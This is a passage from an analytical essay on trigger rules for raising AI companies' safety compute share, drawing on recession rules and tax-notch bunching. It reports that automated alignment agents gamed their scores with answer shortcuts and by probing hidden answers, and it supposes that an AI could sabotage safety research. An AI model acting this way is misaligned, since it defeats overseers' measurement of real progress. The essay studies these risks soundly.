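where D is the average evidence in one reading. With normally distributed errors, D is half the square of the change divided by the error. A 10-point change with an error of 5 gives a D of 2, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds a little over a month of delay. A 5-point change gives a D of 0.5, and the same improvement adds more than four months. Being careful about false alarms is thus cheap when the change is large and expensive when it is small.

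Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, a threshold on a single reading gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. A company could therefore use CUSUM for slow growth and a high single-reading threshold for sudden jumps.

CUSUM relies on errors that differ from month to month. If a flawed benchmark reads 6 points too high every month, the total drifts upward, and a true index of 150 sets off a false alarm after about seven months on average instead of 260. Averaging can't remove such an error either. AI capability has also been growing, so a company would have to decide what counts as a change. It might look for growth faster than forecast by adding up the monthly gaps between the readings and the forecast.

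### The record of the Sahm rule

AI companies have no history of alarms to learn from, but economists do. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money early in a recession. The trigger is a three-month average unemployment rate at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest point in the previous 12 months. The payments would total 0.7% of GDP in the first year.

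This is a step rule with time-averaging. Sahm wanted the first payment to be large because recessions do a lot of damage and people spend large sums sooner. But the trigger can't show how bad a recession will be. Unemployment rose by similar amounts before the 2001 and 2008 recessions, then rose more than twice as far in the 2008 one. Sahm therefore added a second trigger, at 2 percentage points, for further payments that would shrink gradually as unemployment fell.

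*Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) reports that the rule detected all nine US recessions from 1960 to 2022, on average 2.1 months after they began, with no false alarms. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because 0.5 is the lowest threshold that gives no false alarms over those years. The indicator reached 0.5 in June 2003 without a recession, so a lower threshold would have given a false alarm.

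Data from 2024 provided a new test of the rule. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* rose from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July, above the threshold. Sahm said the day the July figure came out that she wasn't concerned that a recession was under way, as Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red*. Michaillat and Saez found that the July figure crossed the threshold only because the official unemployment rate is rounded to one decimal place. With unrounded data, the indicator was 0.49 in July and crossed the threshold in August, at 0.54. If Congress had adopted Sahm's proposal, roughly $200 billion in payments would have begun a month earlier because of rounding.

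Michaillat and Saez offered a more gradual rule that also uses job vacancies. The probability of recession it assigns rises in a straight line from 0% when their indicator is at 0.3 to 100% at 0.8. That probability was 48% in August 2024.

*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat 2025, last revised October 2026) counts the 2024 signal as a false positive because the committee that dates US recessions never declared one. The economy did slow, and industrial production also fell for several months. Several other recession rules also gave false positives at the time.

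Michaillat also tests how to choose a rule that will work on new data. The paper builds 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies, each with a lower and an upper threshold between which the probability of recession rises from 0% to 100%. For each of several past dates, it then selects rules using only the data before that date and scores them on the data that followed.

A wide gap between a rule's thresholds makes its response more gradual, which can soften a false alarm but delay the full response to a real recession. A wide-gap rule selected on data up to 1977 would have put the probability of recession at only 42% in the 2023–2024 slowdown, while the narrower-gap rule that the algorithm used from 1995 on reached 100%. But for the recession that began in August 1981, the wide-gap rule didn't reach 100% until June 1982, five months after the official announcement.

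Of the 34 ways of selecting a rule, the seven that looked only for the earliest first warnings did worst. The earliest rule raised a false alarm, putting the probability of recession near 100% throughout the two-year slowdown. Selecting for early first warnings would be hard to justify even if missing a recession were much worse than a false alarm, because it also did worse on the real recessions. The first warning came early, but the rest of the response came late. In the six tests that contained a recession, the probabilities fell short of certainty by a total of 33 months, compared with 19 for the method that chose the rule quickest to reach 100%.

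The rule is also unreliable outside the United States. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that it identifies only 4 of 11 Japanese recessions, and the OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) finds that its performance varies considerably between countries. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* argues that the 11 US recessions since the Second World War are too few to support a credible statistical rule. A company choosing a threshold for dangerous AI has even less evidence, so it should expect its first threshold to be wrong and plan to revise it.

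The Sahm rule is still in use after its false alarm in 2024. Pringle (2026), in *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’*, reports that Sahm herself warned policymakers in January 2026 not to rely on it too heavily in the current cycle, but her reason was that the labor market no longer follows its usual pattern. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) still lists the rule among four gauges worth watching. A rule can apparently stay in use after one false alarm in more than 60 years, but that is weak evidence that a new signal would stay in use if it were wrong the first time, especially if acting on it is expensive.

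### Do costly misses favor an early step?

Employ America argued for tolerating false alarms in August 2024, when the US central bank was deciding whether to cut interest rates. If the aim is to prevent a recession, it said, an indicator with some false positives is better than one with none, because waiting for certainty means waiting too long. A similar argument about AI would be that a missed alarm could be catastrophic, so a company should move to its full safety share at the first serious sign instead of gradually.

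The arithmetic gives this argument considerable support. In the running example, a step at 160 provides 80 point-months more safety work than the linear rule before the index reaches 200. It also gives up about 12 more days of capability progress, by Greenblatt's formula with labor held fixed. That loss is worth accepting if the extra work has any real chance of preventing a disaster.

Diminishing returns don't justify the gradual rule either. In the earlier model with square-root returns, the best share is (pv/2c)², where p is the probability that danger is real, v is the value of giving all research compute to safety if it is, and c is the cost. With v = 2c, the share starts to rise from its 5% floor when p is 22% and reaches its 25% ceiling when p is 50%. With v = 21c, it starts to rise at 2.1% and reaches the ceiling at 4.8%. If the company thinks the danger level is equally likely to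 be anywhere from 160 to 200, and uses the probability that the index has already passed it as p, the whole rise in the v = 21c case happens between readings of about 161 and 162. That range is far smaller than the measurement error, so in practice the rule is a step.

However, the response looks like a step partly because the safety share is capped at 25%. A company that believed v = 21c would have no reason to stop there. The same formula gives a share of 36% at a probability of 5.7% and 49% at 6.7%. High stakes make the response steep, but they also justify a higher ceiling, and a company that makes a single early jump to 25% could end up doing too little safety work later.

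By the same argument, a company may not need a signal to justify raising its safety share. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the company already puts the probability of danger at 10%, that probability exceeds the 4.8% needed to justify raising the share. The company should raise it now and use the readings to decide whether it can safely lower it later. Someone who wants the company to wait for a trigger at 160 must believe either that danger is quite unlikely at present or that misses are not that much worse than false alarms.

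Very harmful misses are therefore a strong reason to act early, but a weaker reason to act in one jump. The linear rule could also start earlier. If it ran from 140 to 180, it would provide as much safety work in total as a step at 160. It would give a higher safety share than the step if danger began at 155 (12.5% against 5%), but a lower one if danger began at 165 (17.5% against 25%). A company that is very unsure where danger begins might prefer to have some of the extra safety work in place at 155.

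The 12-day trade-off also assumes that the company can make good use of 20 extra percentage points at once. In the running example, it can absorb only 2.5 points a month.

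## How early safety work must begin, given how fast it can grow

A company that can raise its safety share by only 2.5 percentage points a month needs eight months to get from 5% to 25%. Whichever rule it follows, it has to start at least eight months before the index reaches the danger level. The index reading at which it has to start depends on how fast the index grows and how long the company takes to notice and decide.

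### The latest safe trigger

Let D be the danger level, g the index's growth per month, f the months from the first increase to full effort, d the months of delay in measuring and deciding, and m a margin for measurement error. The latest safe trigger is

T = D − g × (f + d) − m.

With no delay and no margin, the running example gives 200 − 5 × 8 = 160, the trigger used so far. If the company needs a month to get its test results and another to approve the change, the trigger drops to 150. A margin of 8 points for measurement error lowers it to 142. Using a three-month average of readings would add another month of lag.

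With monthly readings and a trigger at 150, the company would start late about 41% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 142 would cut that to less than 1%, and the company would start a little over a month early on average. But the index in the example is already at 150 in month 0, so a company with these delays should have started about a month and a half before then.

The formula is most sensitive to growth, because g multiplies both the months of building up and the months of delay. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates how uncertain growth can be. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The table applies those multiples to the running example, leaving out the margin for error.

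| Growth compared with the forecast | Points a month | Latest trigger, no delay | Latest trigger, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 180 | 175 |
| As forecast | 5 | 160 | 150 |
| 1.4 times | 7 | 144 | 130 |
| Double | 10 | 120 | 100 |
| 2.9 times | 14.5 | 84 | 55 |

An error of 8 points in one reading matters much less than being wrong about growth by a factor of two.

### Where the step and the gradual rule give the same result

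The step rule at 160 requires 25% immediately, but the company can't use all of it well for another eight months. Its *useful share*, the part that produces worthwhile safety work, rises by 2.5 points a month from month 2 to month 10, as does the linear rule's requirement. If the readings are error-free and growth matches the forecast, the two rules therefore give the same useful share every month.

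The next table shows what happens if growth changes once the index has passed 160.

| Growth after 160 | Months from 160 to 200 | Useful share at 200, step rule | Useful share at 200, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a month | 8 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 points a month | 4 | 15% | 15% |
| 2.5 points a month | 16 | 25%, reached after 8 months | 25%, reached after 16 months |

When growth doubles, both rules fail equally. The linear rule now requires the safety share to rise 5 points a month and the step rule still requires 25%, but the company can add only 2.5 points a month under either. To be ready for growth to double at 160, it would have had to start at 140, using either a step or a linear rule that rises from 5% at 140 to 25% at 180. A linear rule from 140 to 200 would raise the share too slowly during the extra months, leaving the company with about 22% at the danger level. A gradual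 rule that has to cope with faster growth should therefore start early and, at the expected growth rate, raise the share about as fast as the company can absorb.

When growth halves, the step rule reaches the full share eight months sooner. The company then does 80 more point-months of safety work before the danger level is reached, equal to an extra 20 percentage points for four months. At Anthropic's rate of spending, with research taking two thirds of compute, this extra work would cost nearly $1.8 billion.

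Whether early safety spending is wasted depends on how well the work keeps its value. Tests, tools and experienced staff should still be useful when the models are stronger, but a fix for one model's bad behavior may not be. Trying an idea too soon can also lead a company to wrongly abandon it. Wen and colleagues found that research directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think the same ideas might work on more capable ones.

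The early work also protects against a slowdown that doesn't last. Suppose growth halves at 160, and eight months later, with the index at 180, it jumps to 10 points a month. The company on the step rule already has its 25%. The company on the linear rule has 15% and two months left, so it reaches the danger level with 20%. (Some formal models of compute allocation also favor spending early.)

The two rules perform equally well without measurement error, but with it the step rule unexpectedly does better. If the company never cuts its safety share, the step rule at 160 leaves the share an average of about 1 percentage point short of 25% at the danger level, while the linear rule leaves it about 3 percentage points short. Under the linear rule, a single low reading can hold the share back for a month, and the company never catches up because the requirement is already rising as fast as it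 can follow. Starting both rules 8 points earlier removes nearly all of the shortfall.

The tie also depends on the absorption rate. At 5 percentage points a month, the step rule at 160 would reach 25% in month 6, four months ahead of the linear rule. At 1 percentage point a month, both rules would reach only 13% by the danger level. As the absorption rate falls, the shape of the rule matters less and its starting point matters more.

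### How long measuring takes

A two-month delay is optimistic for an outside assessor. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This delay of nearly four months probably did little harm, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But in the running example, the index grows by more than 18 points in that time, so the trigger would have to move from 160 to about 141, even with no margin for error.

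A company that watches its own models can react sooner than an outsider, but it may still be unsure what the evidence means. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also quite uncertain.

Measurement error may be growing too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure. One cause is a shortage of long enough tasks. Anthropic reports that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, METR could say only that the model managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the most it could measure without new tasks. If the error in the running example doubled to 10 points, the same protection against a late start would require a 16-point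 margin, and the trigger with a two-month delay would fall from 142 to 134.

Using pretraining loss could shorten the delay. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the later stages of training take two months, a company has this indication of the model's strength two months before the final benchmark scores. It would still need the benchmarks to see what the later stages add.

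### What the recent fall in loss does to lead time

Cotra and Denain found that the rate of change in OpenAI's loss figures rose from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, which shows how quickly a comfortable lead time can disappear. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

At the old rate, OpenAI would need 2.8 to 3.7 years to reduce loss from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to between 0.68 and 0.7, where Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities". At the new rate, it would need about five to six months, less than the eight months the company in the running example takes to reach full effort.

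Loss falls as models improve, so the formula adds the fall expected during the lead time to the danger level instead of subtracting it. If the danger level were 0.7 and reaching full effort took eight months with no delay, the latest safe trigger would be about 0.715 at the old rate and 0.804 at the new one. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already below 0.804 but still well above 0.715. A company that set its trigger at 0.715 in January 2026, using the best data then available, would now be months late without knowing it. However, nobody has shown that danger begins at 0.7, and the eight-month figure is invented.

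It is also unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 came five or six months later, which was enough time for OpenAI to apply its backlog of ideas and use compute it already had. If gw is right, the fast decline will end once the backlog is used up. The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

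Loss broke its trend, but two capability measures, the ECI and METR's own index, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text while they work. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

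At the public ECI's recent pace of 16.6 points a year, a company that needs eight months would have to start at about 194 to meet ptd's target for 205. At twice that pace, it would have to start at about 183. These starting points leave more room than the loss figures do, but the 11 points between them still represent about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

A doubling in the rate of progress is a plausible case to plan for. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then kept a steady pace, so the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same change in training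 methods, made later. That would make it weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, but a doubling still halves the time a safety team has to prepare.

A company can't wait to find out whether an acceleration will last, because waiting uses up the months it would need for safety work. It should set its trigger for the fastest growth it finds reasonably likely and accept that it may start too soon. If growth then slows, the company will have done some safety work earlier than it needed to. That is a smaller mistake than wrongly planning for slow growth, because the company can't recover the lost months.

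### What limits the growth of safety work

The figure of 2.5 points a month is an assumption, and no AI company has published its own figure. Compute is unlikely to limit the rate, since a company can quickly move chips from one kind of research to another. The useful share depends more on what happens after the chips are reassigned.

Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, each agent worked for about 89 hours over five days. A training run on the small models took less than two hours, so each agent had time for at least 40 runs in a row, each informed by the last. More agents would have meant more of these sequences, but not longer ones. If a production-scale trial took a week, 40 trials in a row would take more than nine months, however much compute the company added.

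People also still choose most of the research problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company picked this problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, with one objective score for the agents to raise. The summary suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of *research taste*, the sense of which ideas will work. The results give that some support, since even the agents with no assigned directions closed almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers did, but people had already chosen and defined the problem.

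Research taste may be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and gave its models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. The rise over five months is more informative than either win rate, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the rates don't show that the models have better judgment than people.

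Checking results could be the tightest limit on how fast safety work can grow. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

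Even the results the agents got without cheating needed checking. Their best method, developed on chat data, closed 94% of the gap on math problems but only 47% on coding. The second-best method closed 75% on math and made coding performance worse. Someone has to run tests like these before a company relies on a method.

For now, checking the agents' work takes people little time. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less effort than coming up with the ideas would have. They expect checking to get harder if agents trained only to raise scores produce methods that people can't follow. In software, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer would help, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents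 on claude.ai.

An invented example shows how much checking can affect the latest trigger. Suppose 20 people check all the safety research at a share of 5%, and the amount of checking grows in proportion to the share. At 25%, the company needs 100 people. If it can train 10 a month, reaching full effort takes eight months and the latest trigger is 160. If automated reviewers can reliably do half the checking, the company needs only 50 people, reaching full effort takes three months, and the latest trigger moves to 185. The company could get the same benefit by training more people before any alarm, which costs much less than moving 20 percentage points of compute early and makes every later decision less urgent.

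### Whether capability research speeds up first

Automation should raise the absorption rate, but it should also raise the index's growth rate. If it doubles both rates, the company in the running example reaches full effort in four months while the index grows 10 points a month, and the latest trigger stays at 160. If capability research speeds up first, the latest trigger falls to 120.

One forecaster tried to work out which research areas AI would speed up first by scoring ten areas on how easily AI could do so. Five were safety areas, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, and five were capability areas, such as better pretraining methods and more efficient training. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, averaged those ratings with ratings from three AI models, and combined the results into a weighted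 score. The factors with the most weight were how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how much more an area depends on labor than on compute.

Capability research scored 6.45 on average and safety research 5.21, with alignment theory lowest of all at 4.0. The forecaster concluded that most capability areas will speed up tenfold, making ten years' progress in one, before safety research does. One exception is work on new pretraining methods, which scored 5.4, below three of the safety areas, because it needs so much compute.

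The forecast took about a week, and the ratings are judgments. The result depends heavily on the rating for clear feedback, where capability research averaged 7.5 and safety research only 3.4. Without that factor, their overall averages would be almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9. The order could therefore change if safety researchers found ways to score more of their problems reliably, as Chen and colleagues did for ten kinds of misbehavior. Safety research scored much better for needing little compute, but that factor would have to count more than twice as much to put safety ahead.

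How much the low need for compute helps depends on whether extra labor can replace experiments. One set of estimates of this *elasticity of substitution* uses data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to labor when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Labor can replace compute fairly easily if the elasticity is above 1, while near 0 neither is much use without more of the other.

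Economists who compared labor with raw compute estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. But a company may need to experiment on models almost as large as its best one, and those experiments take more compute as models grow. When the economists compared labor with the number of such experiments, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. If labor and compute start out equally important, ten times the labor with no extra compute raises research output 4.6 times under the first estimate and hardly at all under the second. The economists lean toward the second, but they had to guess at much of the data. For instance, they assumed that research compute was the same multiple of training compute at every company in every year.

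More recent evidence rules out the extreme version, in which extra labor is worth nothing without extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that Anthropic's speed-up, probably mostly due to AI, came while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

Such a cap would help safety because it would slow the growth of the index and would matter less for safety research that can use small models. But it would probably arrive late. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, and if the cap is at several times today's pace, growth can double before reaching it.

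### Whether a constant share would be enough

Some people doubt that the safety share needs to rise at all. They argue that a company that gives 5% of its research to safety today could keep giving 5% as AI takes over the work. Each unit of AI labor would become more capable, so the safety effort would grow stronger as the problems got harder.

The argument is sound if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally. If AI doubles the pace of both, the index moves twice as fast, but the company also does twice as much safety work each month. It therefore finishes the same amount of safety work before the index reaches the danger level.

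If the speed-ups differ, the share has to change to keep the two kinds of research in step. The table starts from a share of 5% and assumes that output is proportional to the share.

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Share that keeps them in step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 5 times | 10 times | 2.6% |

The last row covers the case where a compute shortage slows capability research more than safety research. The forecast of research areas supports the middle row, though the 3 is only an example. Safety research may also lag because an AI system with goals of its own could deliberately do it badly, and would have less reason to sabotage work that makes AI more capable.

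Safety work can keep in step and still be insufficient. If 5% is too little today, a constant 5% will produce too little safety work at any speed. The company in the running example has judged that it needs 25% by the danger level, and faster AI labor is no reason to revise that judgment unless the company failed to account for how much stronger the labor would become. In that case, it might have set its full effort too high.

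Some delays don't shrink as AI improves. If AI doubles the growth of the index and the absorption rate, but people still take two months to read the results and approve a change, the index rises 20 points in that time instead of 10, and the latest trigger falls from 150 to 140. At four times the original speed, it falls to 120. A constant share needs no trigger, so it avoids this delay, but only because it doesn't respond to the index. People would still need the same slow meetings to discover that 5% was no longer enough.

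## What a company gains by staying below a threshold

The sections so far have treated errors in a reading as unintentional. But a company that must move compute from capability research to safety whenever its reading rises has a reason to prefer a low reading, and it runs many of the tests itself. How much it gains from a low reading depends on whether the required safety share rises in jumps or gradually. Economists have studied the same problem in income taxes, which can also rise either way.

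### Notches and kinks

A *notch* is a jump in what someone pays at a threshold, and a *kink* is a change in how fast the payment rises. Suppose a country taxes income at 5% up to 100,000 rupees. If it charges 7.5% only on income above that, the schedule has a kink, and a person pays 75 rupees in tax on the next 1,000 instead of 50. If it charges 7.5% on the whole income of anyone who earns more than 100,000, the schedule has a notch. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns one rupee more keeps about 92,500.

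Nobody should want an income slightly above a notch. In the example, a person has to earn about 102,700 to keep 95,000 again, and anyone in between could work less and keep more by stopping at 100,000. Economists call that range *strictly dominated*. If the lower rate is t, the rate jumps by Δt and the threshold is z, the width of the range is

Δt × z/(1 − t − Δt).

Some people who would otherwise have earned more than 102,700 also stop at 100,000, because the small gain isn't worth the extra work. A notch should therefore produce a pile of people just below the threshold, called *bunching*, and a hole just above it. A kink of this kind should produce a smaller pile and no hole.

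In the running example, the step rule has a notch at an index of 160, where the required safety share jumps by 20 percentage points. The linear rule instead has a kink at 160, where the required share starts rising by half a percentage point per index point.

To measure bunching, economists count the people in narrow bands of income and fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many people would have been in each band without the threshold, and any excess over it is bunching. For a small kink,

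excess people = largest reduction in income × people per rupee without the kink.

If the excess is 1,000 people and the curve predicts 2 people per rupee, the largest reduction in income is 500 rupees, or 0.5%. The kink in the example cuts what a person keeps of each extra rupee by about 2.6%. Dividing 0.5 by 2.6 gives an elasticity of about 0.19, meaning that people change their income by about 0.19% when what they keep of each extra rupee changes by 1%.

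### What tax records show

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found visible bunching at only two kinks in the US income tax. One was the income where people first owe tax. The other was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, where bunching was clear but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can explain this second result, since the self-employed have more freedom than employees in what they report.

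Notches have much stronger effects. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*), used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied its own rate to a person's whole income, so there was a notch at every boundary. The incomes of self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch, leaving a hole in the income distribution above it. Wage earners showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.

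A 2008 reform allowed a direct comparison because it let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks. Bunching disappeared where the reform removed a notch. There was sometimes a little bunching at the new kinks, but not enough to rule out chance.

Even at the notches, many people did not respond. About 90% of the wage earners in the strictly dominated ranges, where they could have kept more money by earning less, stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as the trouble of changing jobs or not knowing the tax rules. If only a tenth of the wage earners were able to respond, their bunching would have been ten times as large without frictions. For the self-employed, it would have been two to five times as large.

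People who had experience filing taxes or seemed financially sophisticated were less likely to make this mistake. A leading AI company has lawyers and analysts who would know exactly where a threshold was, so its response is probably closer to the response without frictions.

The notches produced this much bunching even though people were not very sensitive to tax. Kleven and Waseem estimate an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed. A company therefore doesn't have to be especially cynical to respond to a notch, because the jump in cost can be large enough to influence a company that would ignore a small cost.

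Kinks can also cause a lot of bunching if the number they depend on is easy to misreport. A chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* examines Pakistani companies, which had to pay the larger of a tax on profits and a small tax on sales. Companies with a 35% profit tax and a 0.5% sales tax owed the sales tax if their profit was below 1.43% of sales, and the profit tax if it was above. They bunched sharply around that figure, and companies with a lower profit tax rate bunched around 2.5%, where their own switch occurred.

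Most of this bunching must have been misreporting. The sales tax was too small to give companies much reason to change how much they produced, but once they were paying it they no longer gained by exaggerating their costs. By the chapter's formula, even an output elasticity of 1 would have raised the profit rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little to explain the bunching. The linear rule could invite misreporting too, because even the small gain a gradual schedule offers for each false report can be enough if companies lose almost nothing by making one.

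Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) later showed, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, that economists can't infer the elasticity from the amount of bunching without assumptions about how incomes would otherwise have been distributed. A cluster of incomes at 100,000 could mean that people are very sensitive to tax, or that many of them wanted to earn about 100,000 anyway. Economists can still estimate a range for the elasticity by assuming that the underlying distribution doesn't change too steeply. This criticism weakens the estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 more than the finding that people avoid notches, since the bunching disappeared when the 2008 reform removed notches.

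People may also misunderstand kinks. In *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied a US rule that reduces Social Security benefits for people who keep working. People bunched below the kinks, although many had financial reasons to earn more. If executives made the same mistake about the linear rule, some companies might try to stay below 160 even though crossing it would cost them almost nothing at first.

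### A company at 162

Suppose a company's true index is 162. The step rule requires it to devote 25% of its research compute to safety, but only 5% if it reports 159. Understating the index by 3 points therefore lowers the required share by 20 percentage points. Under the linear rule, the same understatement lowers the share by 1 percentage point, from 6% to 5%. For a true index from 163 to 200, a 3-point understatement under the linear rule lowers the share by 1.5 percentage points.

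A company that always understates its index by 3 points gains the same total under either rule. The index grows 5 points a month, so the company's reported index reaches each level 0.6 months late. Under the step rule, the company avoids 20 percentage points of safety share for 0.6 months, or 12 point-months. Under the linear rule, it avoids up to 1.5 percentage points for about eight months, also about 12 point-months. If the company can raise its safety share by only 2.5 points a month, it reaches the danger level about 1.5 points short under either rule.

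But under the step rule with monthly tests, a single false reading can postpone the whole increase by a month and save the company 20 point-months. The company saves nothing if no reading falls between 160 and 163, so the average saving is 12. Under the linear rule, it has to report eight false readings to save 12 point-months, 1.5 with each.

The penalty needed to deter a false reading depends on how much the company gains from it. At Anthropic's rate of spending, with research taking two thirds of compute, one point-month is worth about $22 million. A false reading is therefore worth up to about $440 million under the step rule and about $33 million under the linear rule. If auditors catch one false reading in ten, the fine has to exceed $4.4 billion under the step rule and $330 million under the linear rule. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation,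 so a company that considered only the fine would cheat under either rule. Damage to its reputation might deter it more.

Repeated false readings are easier to detect than a single one. Suppose auditors rerun the company's tests every month, and an honest company's results typically differ from theirs by 2 points. An honest company's result would be at least 3 points below the auditors' about 7% of the time, so one such gap is weak evidence of cheating. An average gap of 3 points over eight months would almost never happen by chance. But auditors of a step rule know which reading matters most. They can repeat the tests many times when the index is near 160 and use their own average to decide whether the company has crossed the threshold, without having to prove that anyone lied.

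A company can also lower its reading without lying, by giving the model less time to think during tests, testing before the final stage of training, or arguing that unreleased models don't count. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored about 7 points above its best released one, which is more than twice the understatement in the example. A good rule would settle the test conditions and which models count in advance.

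So far, the company has only changed what it reports. It could also actually keep its best model at 159, which would be pacing. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two thirds of the wage earners' response in Pakistan was real and the rest was a change in reporting. If AI companies responded in the same proportions, the notch at 160 would do some good while they waited below it.

A company can lose money by crossing the threshold. Suppose each index point brings in another $40 million a month in revenue. Crossing costs about $440 million a month, so a model at 161 would leave the company worse off than one at 159, and the company would not break even until about 171. It would have reason to wait below the threshold and then release a much stronger model. Researchers would lose the chance to study models between 160 and 171, just when safety work is supposed to be expanding. Under the linear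 rule, each extra point costs about $11 million a month and brings in $40 million, so the company has no reason to skip any level.

A company can also stay below a threshold on one measure while getting stronger in other ways, as Kaplan warned about limits on pretraining loss. It would have an incentive to do this under either a continuous schedule or a threshold trigger, but with a trigger the incentive would be strongest just before the threshold.

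### Thresholds in training compute

AI law already contains notches. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order used the number of training operations to pick out models for more scrutiny. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The US order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models above 10^26. SB 53 also uses 10^26.

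No published study appears to examine bunching at either threshold, and such a study would be hard to do. Kleven and Waseem needed Pakistan's official tax records because survey data often contain too much error to show bunching. Most large AI companies don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to rely on outside estimates, which Kaplan says have usually been too high for Anthropic. If estimates can be off by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.95 × 10^26 operations could appear anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 × 10^26, and even a sharp pile just below the threshold would disappear. Bunching would also be harder to detect because there are far fewer large AI models than Pakistani taxpayers.

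Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold. "Fewer than 10^26" could mean 9.9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, and only a cluster of models near the first figure would suggest avoidance.

A company might also stay below the threshold without trying to. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, explains that pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Companies now get much of a model's ability in other ways, such as training it on artificial data or a stronger model's outputs. Kaplan likewise credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

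Anthropic would also have gained little by staying below the 10^26 threshold. "Most" allows for some models above it, and under SB 53 even one such model makes its developer a frontier developer. The company would still avoid some reporting on each model below the threshold, but it already publishes long reports on its models voluntarily. Several models at around 95% of the threshold would be better evidence of avoidance, especially if they appeared only after the law took effect or if the company had cut training runs short.

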